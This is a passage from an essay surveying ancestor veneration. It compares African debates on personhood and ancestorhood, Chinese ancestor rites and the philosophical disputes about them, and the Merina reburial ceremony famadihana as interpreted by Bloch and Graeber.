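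Malcolm Ruel proposed a middle position in the 1982 letters. Many Bantu words for elders and ancestors contain a stem, *-kulu* or *-koro*, related to growing up. Ruel thinks these words refer to what he calls "social growth", which a person gains over time through relationships with others and which need not involve authority. The Kuria of East Africa use related words for a mature person and for an ancestor, but easily tell the two apart. Elders and ancestors both owe their position to their juniors, Ruel says, but the ancestor depends more on the juniors' goodwill and memory. Kopytoff welcomed Ruel's proposal, which is close to Menkiti's idea of personhood as something that grows.

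None of them refuted the others outright, and the subject went out of fashion. According to *Rethinking ancestors in Africa*, research in the 1970s showed so much migration and reorganisation of kin that most anthropologists gave up the lineage theory that Fortes's account relied on.

### Infants, the childless and wrongdoers

When an Akan infant dies, there is no funeral, and the community expects the parents to behave cheerfully. Wiredu explains that a funeral sends a soul to the ancestral world, and a baby has not earned that journey. He calls such children "limbo people". They failed to become full persons through no fault of their own, so they come back to life for a second chance. Menkiti agrees that a baby is not yet a full person but, unless he adds something like the *okra*, his account gives the baby no comparable claim to respect. Gyekye holds that the child was already a person.

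All three accounts are explanations of why parents don't cry when a child dies, and the custom alone isn't enough to show which is right. Parents might hide their grief because the child was not yet a person, because they expect her to return, or because they fear for the next pregnancy. The Suku let even a baby represent the lineage. An infant of the royal line holds the king's title as long as no older member of the lineage is present.

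Under most of these accounts, a childless adult is less likely to become a full person or an ancestor. The Thonga of southern Africa apparently distinguished the dead without offspring, who could be a nuisance, from the ancestors, who had descendants to feed them. Wiredu says that the Akan make marriage and children a condition of full personhood, although they also greatly respect people who raise other people's children. Among the Suku, however, a childless man's sister's sons are his juniors in the lineage, and Kopytoff describes him as remaining their elder after his death.

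The treatment of wrongdoers varies even more. The encyclopedia article *Afterlife*, which surveys African beliefs, describes ancestorhood as an honour for the exemplary dead. The Gikuyu (Kenyatta's Kikuyu) call a good person who has died *mwendwo ni iri*, the people's beloved. Someone whose actions damaged life is *muimwo ni iri*, rejected by the people, who quickly forget him. The Gikuyu had no concept of hell until missionaries introduced it, but to be rejected and forgotten was truly to die. The Akan may also decline to mourn a murderer. But among the Tallensi, as elders repeatedly told Fortes, a liar, adulterer or neglectful father becomes an ancestor equal to any other, provided he leaves a son. The elders did not expect ancestors to reward virtue either, so a scoundrel's descendants had to serve him as dutifully as other people served their ancestors.

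If the Gikuyu reject a man after his death for a crime he did not commit, Gyekye can say that they have wronged a person, at least if he still exists. Menkiti can say that they have misjudged him, since by Menkiti's standard a man becomes a person by carrying out his duties, and this man did. Menkiti would find it much harder to criticise a community that never gave someone a proper place. Among the Tallensi, people of slave or stranger origin could form a lineage attached to their hosts' lineage, but they never gained direct access to the shrine of the host lineage's founder. If the community defines who is a person, these people have no higher standard to appeal to.

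## Chinese ancestor rites

Like the Tallensi, Chinese families have traditionally brought their dead back home, in the Chinese case as wooden tablets. For some 2,500 years, Chinese thinkers have disagreed about whether the dead know about this and whether it matters if they don't.

### From the deathbed to the altar

The classical instructions are mainly in the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian collection that took shape around the first century BCE from older material. In one chapter, *Tan Gong I*, available on the Chinese Text Project in James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, a disciple of Confucius lists the stages of a funeral, in which the body moves only outwards. The mourners put rice and a shell in the dead man's mouth under a window, dress him lightly just inside the door, and dress him fully at the top of the eastern steps. They then coffin him in the guests' place, make a sacrifice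 of departure in the courtyard, and bury him.

In these rites, a man died in stages. Goldin, in *The Consciousness of the Dead as a Philosophical Problem in Ancient China*, describes a ceremony in which the mourners begged the *hun*, one of the person's souls, to return to the body before they declared him dead. On the third day he was coffined at the western steps of his house. The eastern steps belonged to the master and the western steps to his guests, so he was now a guest in his own home. He was buried in the third month, and his son mourned into the third year.

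Village funerals in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries kept the washing, dressing, coffining and procession, and added many other ceremonies. In Ch'i-nan, a village in northern Taiwan, for example, the family held a Taoist ceremony called the *kung-te* on the evening of the funeral to intercede for the dead person in the underworld.

After the burial the family sets up a tablet, a narrow upright piece of wood with the dead person's name on it. In the best-known form of the ceremony, the person inscribing the tablet leaves the character for "lord" (*zhu*) one dot short, so that it reads "king" (*wang*), and an honoured guest adds the dot in red. The dead person can then receive offerings at the tablet. Many families keep a new tablet apart, with its own incense pot, until mourning ends, and then move some of the incense ash into the ancestors' pot. A wife's tablet stands with those of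 her husband's ancestors.

In a household that performs all the rites, somebody burns incense at the altar every day. The family makes larger offerings on the first and fifteenth of the lunar month, at festivals such as New Year, and on the anniversary of each death. On those occasions the family serves the ancestors a cooked meal with bowls and chopsticks, and the living eat it afterwards.

At Qingming, in early April, families weed their ancestors' graves, set out food and burn paper "spirit money" for the dead to spend. This is the most familiar ancestor rite today, but the classical texts do not support it. According to the *Tan Gong*, keeping graves clear of grass "was not a practice of antiquity". Confucius travelled a great deal, so he raised a mound four feet high over his parents' grave to be able to find it. When heavy rain brought the mound down, he wept and said that the ancients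 did not repair their graves. A Tang emperor first gave official approval for grave visits at this season in 732.

*Chinese Religion and Rural Cohesion* (1968) counts all of this as "ancestor worship", including the rites soon after a funeral that help the soul through the underworld, usually towards rebirth. A dead grandmother therefore seems to be at once in her grave, at her tablet and on her way to a new life. Some people explain this by saying that everyone has several souls, but accounts differ on how many there are and where they go, and the family can carry out every rite without settling the matter.

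### How many generations

The *Book of Rites* limits the number of ancestral shrines by rank: the king has seven, a feudal lord five, a great officer three and an ordinary officer one, while common people have none and sacrifice in their living quarters. In the eleventh century the philosopher Cheng Yi objected that people of every rank wore mourning for a great-great-grandfather, so they should all sacrifice to him too.

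Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential Confucian of the later empire, adopted Cheng's limit of four generations in his household manual, *Family Rituals*. The family altar has four niches, for the parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and great-great-grandparents of the head of the family. When the head dies and his son succeeds him, the dead man's tablet goes in the parents' niche and the older tablets each move up one. The couple who were in the last niche are now five generations away from the new head, so the family buries their tablets near their graves. If an older relative is still within four generations of the couple, the tablets go to his house first.

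Actual practice varied. The early Ming state at first allowed commoners to serve only their parents and grandparents. Later families might burn an old tablet instead of burying it, or copy several names onto one board. A rich lineage could also keep tablets in a separate hall, some permanently. *Chinese Religion and Rural Cohesion* suggests that most single-lineage villages would have liked a fine hall, but not all could have one.

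Zhu Xi's limit of four generations is close to Mbiti's four or five, but a Chinese family counts the generations regardless of whether anyone living remembers the dead. The head of the family has usually never met his great-great-grandfather, yet serves him individually. Passing the limit also changes the dead less than it does in Mbiti's account. After the family buries a couple's tablets, the couple can still receive offerings at their grave, and nobody supposes that they have turned into things.

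### Sacrificing as if they were there

The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings. The Chinese Text Project's *Ba Yi* gives Legge's translation: "He sacrificed to the dead, as if they were present." Confucius then says that if he is not present at a sacrifice himself, it is as if he had not sacrificed.

The words "as if" need not mean that the dead were absent. We can tell a nervous speaker to talk as if the audience were friendly even when it is. The second remark makes this reading more likely, since it is about the worshipper's own attention, which he cannot delegate. Goldin, who does not believe in spirits himself, argues that Confucius did. Confucius advised people to keep ghosts and spirits at a distance. He also said that sacrificing to a ghost not one's own is toadying, which implies that sacrificing to one's own is proper.

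In the *School Sayings of Confucius*, a later collection that Goldin thinks nobody can date with certainty, a disciple asks whether the dead are conscious. Confucius declines to say, because he fears that a yes might lead devoted children to harm the living to give the dead a good funeral, and that a no might lead bad children to leave their parents unburied. He adds that the question isn't urgent and that the disciple will find out for himself one day.

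The *Tan Gong* applies the same caution to grave goods. Confucius says there that treating the dead as entirely dead would show a lack of affection, and treating them as entirely alive would show a lack of wisdom. Mourners therefore bury bamboo vessels unfit for use, lutes with unevenly tuned strings, pipes that are out of tune, and bells with no stand. The goods express affection for the dead, but their defects show that the mourners don't expect them to be used.

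People disagreed almost at once about what these goods meant. In the same chapter, a man called Zhong Xian says that the Xia dynasty buried useless vessels to tell people that the dead know nothing, the Yin buried real ones to tell them that the dead do know, and the Zhou, who buried both, were in doubt. Confucius's disciple Zengzi rejects this. He says that useless vessels are for ghosts and real ones are for people, and that the ancients would never have treated their parents as dead. Zengzi thinks the broken lute suits someone who still exists in another form.

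There was also a practical reason for not burying things that worked. *The Than Kung*, an older spelling of the same title, warns that people who gave the dead the vessels of the living might go on to bury living people with them. Queen Dowager Xuan of Qin, who died in 265 BCE, did order that her lover Wei Choufu be buried with her. According to a story Goldin translates, a courtier saved him by asking her whether the dead are conscious. She said they were not. He replied that if she was right, there was no point in burying a man she loved with someone who could not know it, and if she was wrong, her late husband had been getting angrier for years and she would have no time for lovers.

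### Mozi, Xunzi and Zhu Xi

Mozi, who died around 390 BCE and founded a school that rivalled the Confucians, thought they were being evasive. The *Mozi*, the book named after him, compares denying that ghosts exist while still studying sacrifice to making a fishing net when there are no fish.

Mozi held that ghosts exist, and that if everyone believed they rewarded the good and punished the wicked, the state would be in order. As evidence, he cited stories from court annals. In one, King Xuan of Zhou executed his minister Du Bo, who was innocent and had promised to let the king know within three years if the dead were conscious. In the third year, in front of several thousand attendants at a hunt, Du Bo drove up in a plain chariot and shot the king through the heart. The annals are poor evidence, since rulers and fathers used the story to teach a lesson, and a belief's usefulness is not evidence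 that it is true. Mozi also said that even if there are no ghosts, the wine offered to them isn't wasted, because relatives and neighbours drink it together and get on better as a result.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, based his theory of ritual on its benefit to the living. He thought that ritual gives proper form to grief and longing, and he explained unusable grave goods in the same way. Mourners bury a carriage without its metal and leather fittings and send the horses back to the stable, to show that the carriage will not be used. In his chapter on ritual, he says that educated people regard sacrifice as part of the human way, while the common people regard it as serving ghosts.

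Xunzi seems to have thought that a son owes his dead father a decent funeral, although Xunzi's theory may seem to imply that the duty only concerns the father and isn't owed to him. Xunzi says that to treat someone generously in life and meanly in death is to respect him while he has awareness and slight him once he has none. He calls this a kind of betrayal, which implies that there is somebody to betray. But he doesn't explain how a person without awareness can still be owed something.

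His theory also does not give the common people's own reason for making offerings. By his own account, they make them because they think that ghosts receive them. The theory may still explain why the custom does them good.

Archaeologists often infer from a well-stocked tomb that the family expected the dead person to use the contents. Drawing on Xunzi, Goldin warns that this inference would be wrong if the family were followers of Xunzi. But some people do seem to have expected to use what was buried with them. One old scholar asked his children to bury him with a copy of a classic and something to write with, apparently so that he could go on studying.

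Zhu Xi wanted to explain how an offering could reach an ancestor. He thought everything consists of *qi*, a kind of breath or vital stuff. When a person dies, his *qi* scatters, but not immediately, and his descendants are made of the same *qi*. In Zhu's view, a descendant who sacrifices with complete sincerity can therefore make the ancestor's *qi* gather again and respond. He answered the objection that a remote ancestor's *qi* must have gone long ago by comparing *qi* to water, which runs through both an earlier wave and a later one even though the waves are different.

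Zhu Xi's theory explains the old rule that spirits do not consume offerings from people who are not of their kind, since on his view a stranger has the wrong *qi*. In the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle of early China, a living man cites this rule to the ghost of a prince, who plans to hand his country over to a neighbouring state whose people will then sacrifice to him.

But it is hard to say who receives the offering. If the father's *qi* has scattered and comes together only while his son is sacrificing, he does not seem to exist or want food between sacrifices. He may be more like a response to the sacrifice than a person. Wang Chong, a sceptic of the first century CE, had already used *qi* to argue that the dead do not become ghosts. He said that the blood vessels produce *qi*, so when they dry up it is extinguished, the body turns to dust, and nothing remains that could become a ghost.

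### Ritual as acting "as if"

In *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), Adam Seligman, Robert Weller, Michael Puett and Bennett Simon offer a general theory of ritual that resembles Xunzi's. They think that people who perform a ritual create a shared "as if" world and act in it, whereas modern readers tend to treat a ritual as a sincere statement, so that bowing to a tablet must express a belief that somebody is there. For example, a father who says "please" when he tells his daughter to pass the salt is treating her as if she were free to refuse, without lying or claiming that she is free. If families keep talking this way, they may come to treat one another better.

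Puett, a historian of China, argues that in ancestor rites the living act as if the dead were kind ancestors and they themselves were devoted descendants. In his account, the dead are otherwise dangerous or indifferent, and the family may not have got on with them while they were alive. Neither role is reliably true once the rite ends, so the family has to repeat it the next season. In the classical sacrifice, the family fed a living "personator", usually the dead man's grandson, who stood in for him. The dead man's son therefore had to bow to his own child, and each learned what it was like to be in the other's position.

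The texts give this reading a good deal of support. In a chapter on the meaning of sacrifices in the Chinese Text Project's *Book of Rites*, the son is to prepare by thinking about how his parents sat, laughed and spoke, and what they liked to eat, until he seems to see them at their place. According to another chapter, *Ji Tong*, sacrifice "has its birth in his heart", and a good son does not sacrifice for what he can get.

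Many worshippers have meant their offerings literally and expected something in return. In an inscription on his bronze bells, which Goldin quotes, a man named Xing says that he means to make his dead forebears happy and wants long life and good fortune from them. In a poem in the ancient *Book of Odes*, the spirits are all drunk, and the personator, the young man who stands in for them, may then leave. Goldin thinks the ancestors really were supposed to speak through the young man's body, and argues that nobody could make sense of the rite without grasping that idea. A text from a tomb at Fangmatan, in which a man called Dan claims to have spent three years as a ghost, includes the advice not to pour soup over the food, because ghosts won't eat it.

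Puett can accept most of this. He doesn't need Xing to doubt that his forebears exist, because the pretence in the rite may be that they are well disposed. A man can be sure that his dead father is still around but unsure that his father ever liked him, and so still have a use for an "as if". With this defence, however, the theory may describe how the rites affect a family, but it leaves open whether the family believes that somebody is there, as Dan's readers evidently did.

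### One family's ancestor is another's ghost

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf worked in and around Sanxia (San-hsia), a market town in northern Taiwan. In the essay *Gods, Ghosts, and Ancestors* (1978, first published 1974), he argues that people there modeled their picture of the supernatural world on their own society. They saw the gods as officials, the ancestors as kin, and the ghosts as strangers, especially the bandits and beggars whom a villager would pay to go away.

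His main evidence is the way people treated ancestors, ghosts and gods. They fed ancestors indoors at the family altar, with the sort of meal the family ate, and fed ghosts outside the house. They gave gold spirit money to gods and silver to ancestors and ghosts. Evans, in notes to a comparison of Chinese and Roman cults of the dead, cites Stephan Feuchtwang's finding that incense offerings followed a different grouping in another Taiwanese village, where people burned an even number of sticks for ancestors and an odd number for gods and ghosts. The type of money seems to mark rank, and the number of sticks seems to mark kinship.

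Whether a dead person is a ghost therefore depends on their relationship to the living. A dead woman is an ancestor to her grandchildren and a ghost to the family next door, much as a living woman is a grandmother in one house and a stranger in another. Wolf placed the dead on a scale from true ancestors to "almost ghosts", who had nobody or almost nobody to look after them. A daughter who died unmarried was in a particularly bad position, because a woman's place was with her husband's ancestors. Some families found a living man to marry her spirit, so that his descendants would serve her.

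The idea is much older than Wolf's villagers. According to the *Zuo Commentary*, in 535 BCE the people of the state of Zheng were terrified of the ghost of Boyou, a nobleman whom his rivals had killed. Two of his enemies had died on the days his ghost named in a dream. The minister Zichan gave Boyou's son a position so that he could serve his father properly, and the trouble stopped. Zichan explained that ghosts do no harm once they "have a place to come home to". A ghost could also become a god, as in Evans's example of Seijiro Morikawa, a Japanese police officer whom Taiwanese villagers deified after his death because he had been good to them.

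Menkiti thought that the dead who have lost their place in a family have also stopped being persons. Wolf's account suggests that they may still be persons, since it treats them as strangers, and we usually think of strangers as persons. A ghost from outside the family can still be hungry, and people put food out for him, but nobody in particular is responsible for feeding him every day.

Ancestors could harm the families they lived with. Wolf collected fifteen case histories of such harm in Sanxia. In one, the ancestors had condemned a family to perpetual poverty, and in another they had driven a son to banditry. People usually explained this by saying that the family had neglected its offerings. These cases contradict the claim of Francis Hsu, who had studied a town in south-western China, that people always regard their own ancestors as benevolent. They are also evidence against the view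 that the offerings were only a way of handling grief, because people blamed particular misfortunes on particular dead relatives.

### Property received and offerings owed

In *The Cult of the Dead in a Chinese Village* (1973), Emily Ahern examined who had to make offerings to whom in Ch'i-nan, near Sanxia. She found that the obligation depended only partly on descent. A man who belonged to the lineage, married, had sons and left them property was certain of a place in the ancestral shrine and of regular offerings. Cases in which descent and property did not go together were more informative.

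A childless man could adopt an heir or leave his land to a kinsman or even a stranger, and whoever took the land had to worship him. Someone could become responsible for a dead man merely by using his property. A father who disinherited one of his sons released that son from any duty to look after him in the afterlife, but an only child had to attend to his or her parents in any case.

Wolf found the same pattern in marriages where a man with no sons brought a son-in-law into the house to carry on the family. This is a useful check because it comes from a second fieldworker and from a situation where heirs' duties are easily disputed.

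Ahern's findings are hard to reconcile with Zhu Xi's account. If only a descendant has the right *qi*, a stranger's offerings should be useless, yet the villagers expected a stranger who farmed a dead man's field to feed him. They probably thought of the offerings as a debt, as Mesak did, though they might have replied that bad offerings are better than none.

If the duty to perform the rites is a debt, the living owe it to the dead man himself. The clearest evidence is that a father who disinherits his son can cancel the son's duty, either while he is alive or after his death through a medium or divination. Still, a farmer who puts up a tablet for the previous owner of his field may only be afraid that a hungry ghost could harm the crops.

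### Who keeps the rites now

In a 2023 telephone survey, 70% of Taiwanese adults said that in the past twelve months they had offered their ancestors money or other things they may need in the afterlife (Pew Research Center, *Rituals honoring deceased ancestors vary widely in East and Southeast Asia*, 2024). About eight in ten had burned incense for them (Pew Research Center, *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies*). About seven in ten said it is important to follow traditional rites at a relative's funeral. Only 28% had a family gravesite, but 86% of those visited it at least once a year.

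In the same survey, 38% of Taiwanese respondents said that in the past year they had told their ancestors about events in their lives. Religion News Service reports that 36% say the spirit of an ancestor has visited them at some time, although only 11% call religion very important to them. Few feel that an ancestor has ever punished them, in contrast to Wolf's fifteen cases. People may have become less afraid of their ancestors since the 1960s, but the two sets of findings are hard to compare because Wolf was collecting stories of misfortune, while Pew telephoned a cross-section of the public.

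In 2018, three-quarters of adults in China had visited a family grave in the past year, according to Pew Research Center's *Is China a religious country or not?* (2023), which relies on data from Chinese academics because mainland China does not allow foreign organisations to run surveys. The rites have nevertheless changed. *Changes in Perceptions of Ancestors*, based on fieldwork in a Liaoning village in 1987 and 1988, describes how people's views of their ancestors changed considerably over the twentieth century. Village elders still run funerals in the countryside, but Kipnis finds in *The Funeral of Mr. Wang* that city families lack both the land and the elders, and turn to state funeral homes, cemeteries and small private businesses.

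The most puzzling figure in the mainland data is that only 10% of adults believe that the dead have living spirits, or ghosts. If we take this at face value, most people at the graves act as if the dead had spirits without believing it, and the view Xunzi attributed to an educated minority is now the majority view. Fieldwork by the sociologist Anna Sun, which Pew cites, offers some independent support. She found that people can find the grave rites meaningful without being convinced that the food and money reach the dead.

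But the question may have missed some believers. If the interviewers used *gui*, the ordinary word for a ghost, they were asking about the frightening spirits of other people's dead. A woman who burns paper money for her mother at Qingming could truthfully answer no and still think her mother receives it, because she would never call her mother a *gui*.

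## Reburial in highland Madagascar

Merina families, who live in the central highlands of Madagascar, hold a ceremony called *famadihana*, at which they take their dead out of the tomb, rewrap them, and return them or move them to another tomb. They wrap the remains of several ancestors in one cloth, much as a Chinese family might copy the names of several old ancestors onto one board. The Betsileo, further south, hold the ceremony too. The Malagasy word for an ancestor, *razana*, also means a corpse.

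### The ceremony

In *Dancing With Corpses Reconsidered* (1995), the American anthropologist David Graeber describes eight or nine famadihana he attended around the town of Arivonimamo, most in the nearby community of Betafo. The order of events hardly varied.

A family holds a famadihana because enough years have passed, or because a dead relative has complained in a dream of being cold. The sponsor asks an astrologer for a suitable date. Under an old colonial law, he also has to register the names of the dead with the local government and pay a tax on each tomb. Over the next two or three months he tells everyone connected with the tomb and raises money for the feast, the band and the *lambamena*, mantles of Malagasy silk.

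The feast can come before anyone opens the tomb. WWRN's *In Madagascar, digging up the dead divides families*, a fairly old, undated newspaper report, describes how the family of Georges Rakotomalala, a butcher, cooked a bull and two pigs overnight and served 1,400 people stew for breakfast. An August 2026 report, allAfrica's *Madagascar*, describes families in the Betsileo locality of Imady sacrificing a zebu beforehand and serving rice and meat on a huge mat.

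The night before the ceremony, the sponsor and a few close kin climb onto the tomb and call out the names of the dead, asking any who have strayed to come back. The next day the astrologer leads several hundred people to the tomb, with a band, a flag and photographs of important ancestors. Men dig away the earth covering the stone door. Only people who still live on the ancestral land have the right to do this, and they may demand rum before they start if the sponsor lives elsewhere.

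The men go down with candles or lamps, splash rum on each body, ask for its blessing and roll it onto a mat. As they bring it up, they shout its name, and the crowd shouts back. They carry it three times round the tomb and lay it across the laps of women who sit in rows. The dead lie in order of rank, from east to west or from north to south. People pour honey and rum over them and tuck sweets, coins and ginger into the cloth. A widow may bite a stick of tobacco in half and give her husband the other piece.

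Then the men wrap each body in new sheets and silk, or in polyester for less important ancestors. They leave the old cloth on, never let the body touch the ground, and tie the bundle as tightly as they can. Everyone dances round the tomb with the dead again, much more roughly, before the men put the bodies back on their shelves. After the speeches, often around nightfall, the astrologer returns to bury magical objects by the door, which are meant to keep the ghosts inside.

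The largest ceremonies honour one person who has never had a famadihana. The family first opens the tombs of that person's parents and grandparents, and brings out the person being honoured last. In 1990 the widow and children of a man named Rakotondrazaka, who had died in 1982, opened four tombs for him. One held many bodies not directly related to his family. They were the ancestors of a rich, childless woman who had left him her land on condition that he look after them, much as a villager in Ch'i-nan had to feed the dead man whose field he took. By the time the men brought out Rakotondrazaka, some of the men looked as if they were in physical pain, and his daughter Irina broke down in tears. The others reminded her, as they do whenever someone weeps, that this was a celebration.

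### Moving the dead and rewrapping them

In the nineteenth century, famadihana meant moving a body from one burial place to another. A family might do this to bring a grandfather into a newly built tomb, or because someone had died far from home. Sometimes an astrologer had judged it too dangerous to open the tomb when the person died, so the body had been buried temporarily in a shallow grave outside. While the tomb was open, people often rewrapped the other bodies in new cloth as well. By about the end of the century, some families were opening tombs only to rewrap the dead, and everyone Graeber met between 1989 and 1991 took this to be the point of the ceremony.

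Moving a body to a new tomb and rewrapping the dead still overlap. Rakotomalala's family wanted to move a cousin from an old tomb to their new one, but the diggers brought out the wrong body. By custom, they could not put it straight back, so the family wrapped all eight bodies in the old tomb, returned seven and carried the cousin up the road to the new tomb.

Accounts of how often families hold the ceremony differ partly because some figures count from a death and others from the tomb's last opening. Interia's *Drugi pogrzeb po siedmiu latach*, a Polish news article, gives seven years from a death to the person's first famadihana and five years between openings of a tomb. People around Arivonimamo told Graeber that a tomb's occupants need new cloth every six or seven years, depending on the tomb. After a death, the body must lie undisturbed until it is dry, which sets a minimum wait. Rakotondrazaka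 waited eight years. The time between openings depends on custom and money, and Rakotomalala needed eighteen years to save enough. A figure such as seven years is therefore best read as the interval families aim for.

### Bloch on the group in the tomb

Maurice Bloch's *Placing the Dead* (1971) gives the classic interpretation of the ceremony. As Graeber summarises it, Bloch worked in a part of Imerina, the Merina homeland, that a great many people had left. They still drew their identity from a descent group with its own ancestral territory, which Bloch called a deme, even if their families had moved away long before.

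A clerk in the capital and her second cousin, a trader on the coast, may belong to the same deme without ever working, eating or voting together, but both can expect to lie in the same tomb. Bloch claims that because the group no longer exists in daily life, people assemble it in death by collecting and arranging the bodies. The ceremony gives them an image of a timeless order of ancestors, separate from births, harvests and the accidents of ordinary life. A dead woman enters that order as one of the group, without the quarrels and changes of address that made her different from her cousins.

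This explains why a family that has lived elsewhere for decades will dig up its dead and bring them back. Jacquot Randriamampianina, who represents one of the families of Imady, gave allAfrica a similar reason in 2026, saying that famadihana recalls the ties that hold the large family together and introduces each new generation to it.

The history of slavery also supports Bloch. About a third of the Merina population descends from slaves. Graeber (1997) writes in *Painful memories* that people called these slaves "lost people". Capture had cut them off from their own ancestors' land, and most had no proper tomb. After emancipation in 1896, freed families who stayed in Imerina pooled their money to build stone tombs like those of free people. They evidently thought that a family without a tomb had no secure place among its neighbours.

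Each tomb has a founding ancestor, the *razambe*, on the highest shelf, and in principle the shelves belong to the lines of his or her children. In practice, a tomb does not simply record descent, because most men and almost all women can choose among several tombs, through marriage, fosterage or blood brotherhood as well as descent. One man in serious debt tried to sell his place. Parents can also take away a child's place with the curse "you will never enter the family tomb".

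### Graeber on ancestors who punish

Around Arivonimamo, descent groups still ran local politics. Graeber therefore asked what the dead were supposed to do to the living and how the living treated the dead.

According to Irina, an ancestor called Andrianambololona asked for new cloth in 1931. His descendants gave it to him, his wife and his daughter, but forgot three of his retainers, whom an earlier generation had buried at the foot of the tomb. The next afternoon the town burned down. The ancestor then came back and threatened to kill the man he had spoken to unless his descendants wrapped everybody, so they opened the tombs again.

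Several people told Graeber this story, but the few older men he asked said that nothing like it had happened. They described ancestors as kind guardians of the community. Women were more willing to call ancestors *masiaka*, meaning savage or cruel. Everyone knew stories in which an ancestor destroyed someone's crops with hail for growing garlic in the wrong place, or killed a man with lightning for moving a body against a tomb's rules. When Graeber asked what would happen if a family gave up famadihana, people answered at once that its children would die or that the family would become ill or poor. They were much vaguer about the benefits of holding one.

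He explains the older men's reluctance by their position. A successful Merina man wants to become a razambe himself. He therefore has to keep his children and grandchildren around him, with land if he can and the threat of a curse if he must. He also has to outshine his own ancestors, because the more people remember a father, the less they will remember his sons. In Betafo, people still spoke of a man's field or house more than ten years after he died.

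After twenty years and several ceremonies, the dancing and binding have reduced a body to red dust that nobody can tell from the remains of its shrouds. The family can then wrap it together with another body. Children who died young are usually the first to share a wrapping, with their parents, followed by adults who left no descendants to buy them cloth. Wives commonly share one with their husbands. People soon forget the names of those wrapped with someone else. Graeber found that, apart from one or two razambe, nearly all the names people called out at a tomb belonged to people who had died in the previous ten or fifteen years. Few families keep a list of the names, although most Merina can read and write.

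Graeber concludes that descendants use a rite of remembrance to free themselves from the people they remember. The women hold the dead on their laps and give them sweets, as they would a small child, while the men tie them up and shut them in. He thinks even the blessing people ask for is mostly a release. When teenagers studying in the capital complained that they could not avoid pork there, their elders blessed them and so freed the whole deme from the taboo. A widow who wants to marry again is said to ask her dead husband for release too. She throws a granite stone at his tomb and takes a piece of quartz home. If she thinks she needs his permission, she presumably thinks she owes him something, but he seems to get no chance to refuse, unlike the dead man on Luang.

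Graeber observed the crushed bodies, the missing names and the stories of punishment. He inferred that the rite's hidden purpose is to be rid of the dead, and he admits that participants would probably disagree. His later work gives a reason to doubt this inference. He had the impression that descendants of slaves, who had too few ancestors rather than too many, thought of their ancestors as kinder and approached them with more sincere piety, yet they performed the same rite. If people who want more ancestors also bind and dance with their dead, rough handling alone can't show that someone wants to be rid of them.

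The forgetting also has more ordinary explanations. Families mostly combine the remains of ancestors who are already nearly forgotten, and several people told Graeber that they did it to save money on cloth. In WWRN's report, one of Rakotomalala's relatives wrote names on the new shrouds in ballpoint. Some families carry the dead through town to show them what has changed and to introduce the children born since the last ceremony, which suggests that these families are not trying to forget them. Graeber argues persuasively that the ceremony leads to most names being forgotten, but he has shown much less about what people want from it.

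### Where Bloch and Graeber conflict

Graeber says he is starting from another of Bloch's points, that famadihana connects memory with violence, more than he is disputing Bloch's argument. Some of their differences come from where they worked. Bloch saw groups that met only in the tomb, while Graeber saw groups that still argued over rice fields, so each may be right about his own area. Bloch's timeless order also doesn't have to be permanent in fact. Graeber often found in old documents that the man everyone took for a tomb's original ancestor was only its builder. An image of permanence can survive many such changes and may depend on them.

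Bloch thought that famadihana differed from the secondary burials Robert Hertz described, because it works on the memories of the living and does not release a soul. Graeber replies that the recently dead linger in those memories in much the same half-alive way as the souls Hertz described. Niesyto's *Exhumation in the tradition of the Betsileo tribe in Madagascar* describes a rite closer to Hertz's passage, in which a dead person gains the status of an ancestor.

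Bloch and Graeber disagree mainly about authority. Bloch was interested in how ritual makes the power of elders seem legitimate, while Graeber thinks this ritual weakens a dead elder's hold on his family. People told him that children might hold a famadihana for their father to ask for his blessing before they divided his land, which does look like the end of his control over it. But the same ceremony may strengthen the authority of the tomb's founder, whose bundle or reputation eventually absorbs the lesser dead. If so, Graeber is right about most fathers, but Bloch's view better fits the few who become a razambe.

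### Belonging without being anyone in particular

Suppose a girl called Soa dies at the age of four, and at a later famadihana her family wraps her remains with her mother's. Fifty years later, nobody knows her name, and her mother's bundle is part of a larger one that the family calls a combined great ancestor. The family still carries the bundle out, gives it rum and cloth, and dances with it. Soa is included in all this, because the family can't now exclude her without excluding everyone else in the bundle.

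Unlike Soa, some of the nameless dead still receive attention as individuals. The first grave that Rakotondrazaka's family opened in 1990 held the skeleton of a man whose name nobody knew. The family presumed that he had died in a poison ordeal before colonial times and that his own relatives had kept him out of their tomb as a witch. But he had once appeared to Rakotondrazaka's eldest son and asked for attention, and the family had included him ever since. Soa belongs to the tomb more securely than he does, but nobody can do anything for her alone.

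So her membership consists in how people treat the bundle. Whether it also gives her moral standing depends on whether she still exists as someone who could be cold. If she does, a family that neglects the bundle may wrong her without knowing that she ever existed. If she doesn't, the family may still have a duty to keep the tomb in order, but it would owe this to other people.

Merina people's statements do not settle the matter. A thief once stole unused shrouds from Andrianambololona's tomb, and Graeber asked a married couple, who had just told him about the fire, why the man hadn't been afraid of so dangerous an ancestor. They answered that there had just been a famadihana, so the ancestor wasn't cold any more, and the husband added that otherwise he was "really nothing but a pile of dust". Andrianambololona seems to be a person mainly when his descendants don't serve him, whereas Zhu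 Xi's ancestor gathers and responds when they do.

Mbiti's living-dead lose their humanness when the last person who knew them dies. Soa loses her name about as soon, or sooner, but she keeps her place as long as her descendants or her cousins' descendants open the tomb. She can eventually lose that place too. Low mounds all over the hillsides cover old tombs whose remaining occupants nobody remembers.

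Theft can end the relationship faster. A widower named Narilala told allAfrica that in 2019 thieves took all the bones, including his wife's, from his family's tomb near Ambohimalaza and left only scraps of silk. He used to visit every 1 November but has stopped. He may only find it too painful, but without her remains, knowing her name and having the tomb still standing were not enough to bring him back. In January 2026, allAfrica reported that gendarmes had found only four of twelve bodies still in a tomb in the district of Arivonimamo, where Graeber had worked.

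### Plague, cost and Christianity

Plague still occurs in Madagascar, mostly in the central highlands. *Understanding the Persistence of Plague Foci in Madagascar*, a 2013 review, reports that people have fallen ill with it during famadihana, which suggests that handling infected corpses might revive the disease. The Ministry of Health therefore recommended waiting seven years before exhuming a plague victim's body or moving it to another village, although no one had studied how long the bacterium survives in a corpse.

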